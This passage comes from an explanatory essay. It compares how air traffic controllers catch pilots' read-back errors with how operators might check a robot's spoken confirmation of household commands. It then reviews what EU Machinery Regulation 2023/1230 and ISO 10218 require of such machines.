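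Controllers have good reasons to accept many omissions. In one exchange at Kennedy airport in New York, the pilot did not repeat an instruction to turn right, and the controller accepted the omission. Chen and colleagues suggest that both knew a right turn was the only sensible way to reach the runway. But if short read-backs are normal, a missing item is only a weak sign of a misunderstanding. An operator who is used to hearing longer commands shortened to "red cup, upper shelf" won't notice that "once it's dry" is missing. A robot should therefore always repeat conditions, even if it shortens the rest.

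A correct read-back doesn't guarantee the right action either. One pilot read back the right radio frequency and then dialled the wrong one, much as a VLA can name the right cup and take another. A read-back may also come from the wrong listener. In the tower recordings, a pilot accepted permission to land that the controller had given to a flight with a similar number from the same airline. In the approach recordings, pilots answered 79 times with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and about half of these mismatches went uncorrected. Someone who commands several robots by voice would need each read-back to include the robot's name.

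### What happens after a missed error

Most missed errors in aviation do no harm, because the read-back is only one of several checks. Controllers also watch the aircraft on radar or from the tower. In one case, a controller missed a wrong heading in the read-back and later had to correct the aircraft's course.

Chen and colleagues estimate that one in 163,000 uncorrected read-back errors at US airports leads to a runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission). They assume one wrong read-back per hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 towers, 24 hours a day. The 1994 tower recordings, which left out the quiet hours, contained about 0.4 wrong read-backs per hour. With that rate and the 37% of errors that tower controllers missed, the estimate becomes roughly one in 60,000, which is still a very small risk per error.

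The rare exceptions can be deadly. In August 2009, a light aircraft and a helicopter collided over the Hudson River, killing nine people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US investigators listed a controller's phone call, unrelated to his work, among the probable causes. The call distracted him from his duties, including correcting the pilot's read-back of a radio frequency.

Chen and colleagues propose a program that would transcribe both sides of a controller's conversation and compare them. It would sound an alert only if the controller had not corrected an error within a set time. They asked ten retired controllers about the design. The controllers liked the delay but rejected a feature that would have suggested what to say, because it took too much of the decision away from them.

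A robot could use a similar program, but the program would need its own microphone and speech recogniser. If the program used the robot's transcript and the robot had misheard "cup" as "cap", the robot would read back "cap" and the program would find no mismatch.

### How far the aviation figures apply to robots

Some differences make a controller's task easier than a robot operator's:

- Controllers and pilots are trained, and they use fixed phrases in which each number has a known role. A household command can take almost any form.
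- Most messages are short. In the 1993 en route report, 78% of instructions contained one or two pieces of information. "Put the red cup on the upper shelf once it's dry" contains at least four. In the approach recordings, the rate of wrong read-backs rose from 0.7% for messages with one piece of information to 3.6% for those with five.
- Pilots often ask when they are unsure. They requested 284 repeats in the four sets of recordings, about twice as many as the wrong read-backs they gave. Robots that run on current models seldom ask, so more of their doubtful readings would reach the operator as confident statements.

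In practice, people also alter fixed phrases. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) reports that pilots said "three point five" for an altitude of 3,500 feet and rounded off the numbers in their own call signs. In the same recordings, though, full read-backs made up more than 82% of responses, an improvement on the 60% in the 1996 report.

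Other differences favour the robot operator. Controllers handle many aircraft, and in the busiest hour that Lennertz and colleagues recorded, someone was speaking on the frequency 64% of the time. Controllers also have to remember strings of digits, whereas a robot operator can look at an outlined cup. A hit rate above 68% therefore seems achievable with a single robot and a visible object, at least while the operator is paying attention. The rate could easily fall below 68% if the operator has to check long spoken read-backs from several robots.

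Aviation is also moving some instructions from speech to text. Lennertz and colleagues made their recordings before the planned introduction of a system that sends written instructions to the cockpit. In some versions, the pilot can load these instructions by pressing a button or two. This removes mishearing errors, though a controller can still send the wrong message and a pilot can still misread it. Similarly, an operator who taps a cup on a screen avoids the risk that the robot mishears a word.

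### What the law requires

Aviation rules make a particular person responsible for checking the read-back, whereas European machinery law makes the manufacturer responsible for what the machine communicates. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and, according to its corrected text, applies from 20 January 2027. Annex III lists the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before a company can sell it in the EU.

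A passage in section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, covers machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is intended to be fully or partially "self-evolving". Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately and communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". These two examples correspond to the first two transparency levels.

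This passage does not cover conventional robots that follow fixed rules, even if they take spoken commands and often misread them. It is less clear whether it covers a VLA that stops learning before it goes on sale. Section 1.1.6 is also meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, so a manufacturer could reasonably design the explanation to reassure operators rather than to help them object.

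Section 1.2.1 of the same annex requires that the control systems of these machines not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. A misread command usually breaks neither rule. If the robot's defined task is to put dishes away, carrying the blue cup to the lower shelf is within that task, even if the operator meant a different cup.

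ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. One part is for companies that make robots and the other is for those that install them. The new edition incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people and adds cybersecurity requirements. It is mainly about preventing physical injury, through measures such as protective stops and limits on speed and force. A robot arm that misreads a command and moves the wrong cup can still satisfy all of these measures if it moves slowly and gently.

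Neither the regulation nor the standard sets a minimum hit rate for misread commands, a maximum false-alarm rate or an experiment for measuring them. The regulation comes closest to a criterion with the word "comprehensible", but an announcement such as "I will put the cup on the shelf because you asked me to" can be comprehensible without showing which cup the robot has chosen.
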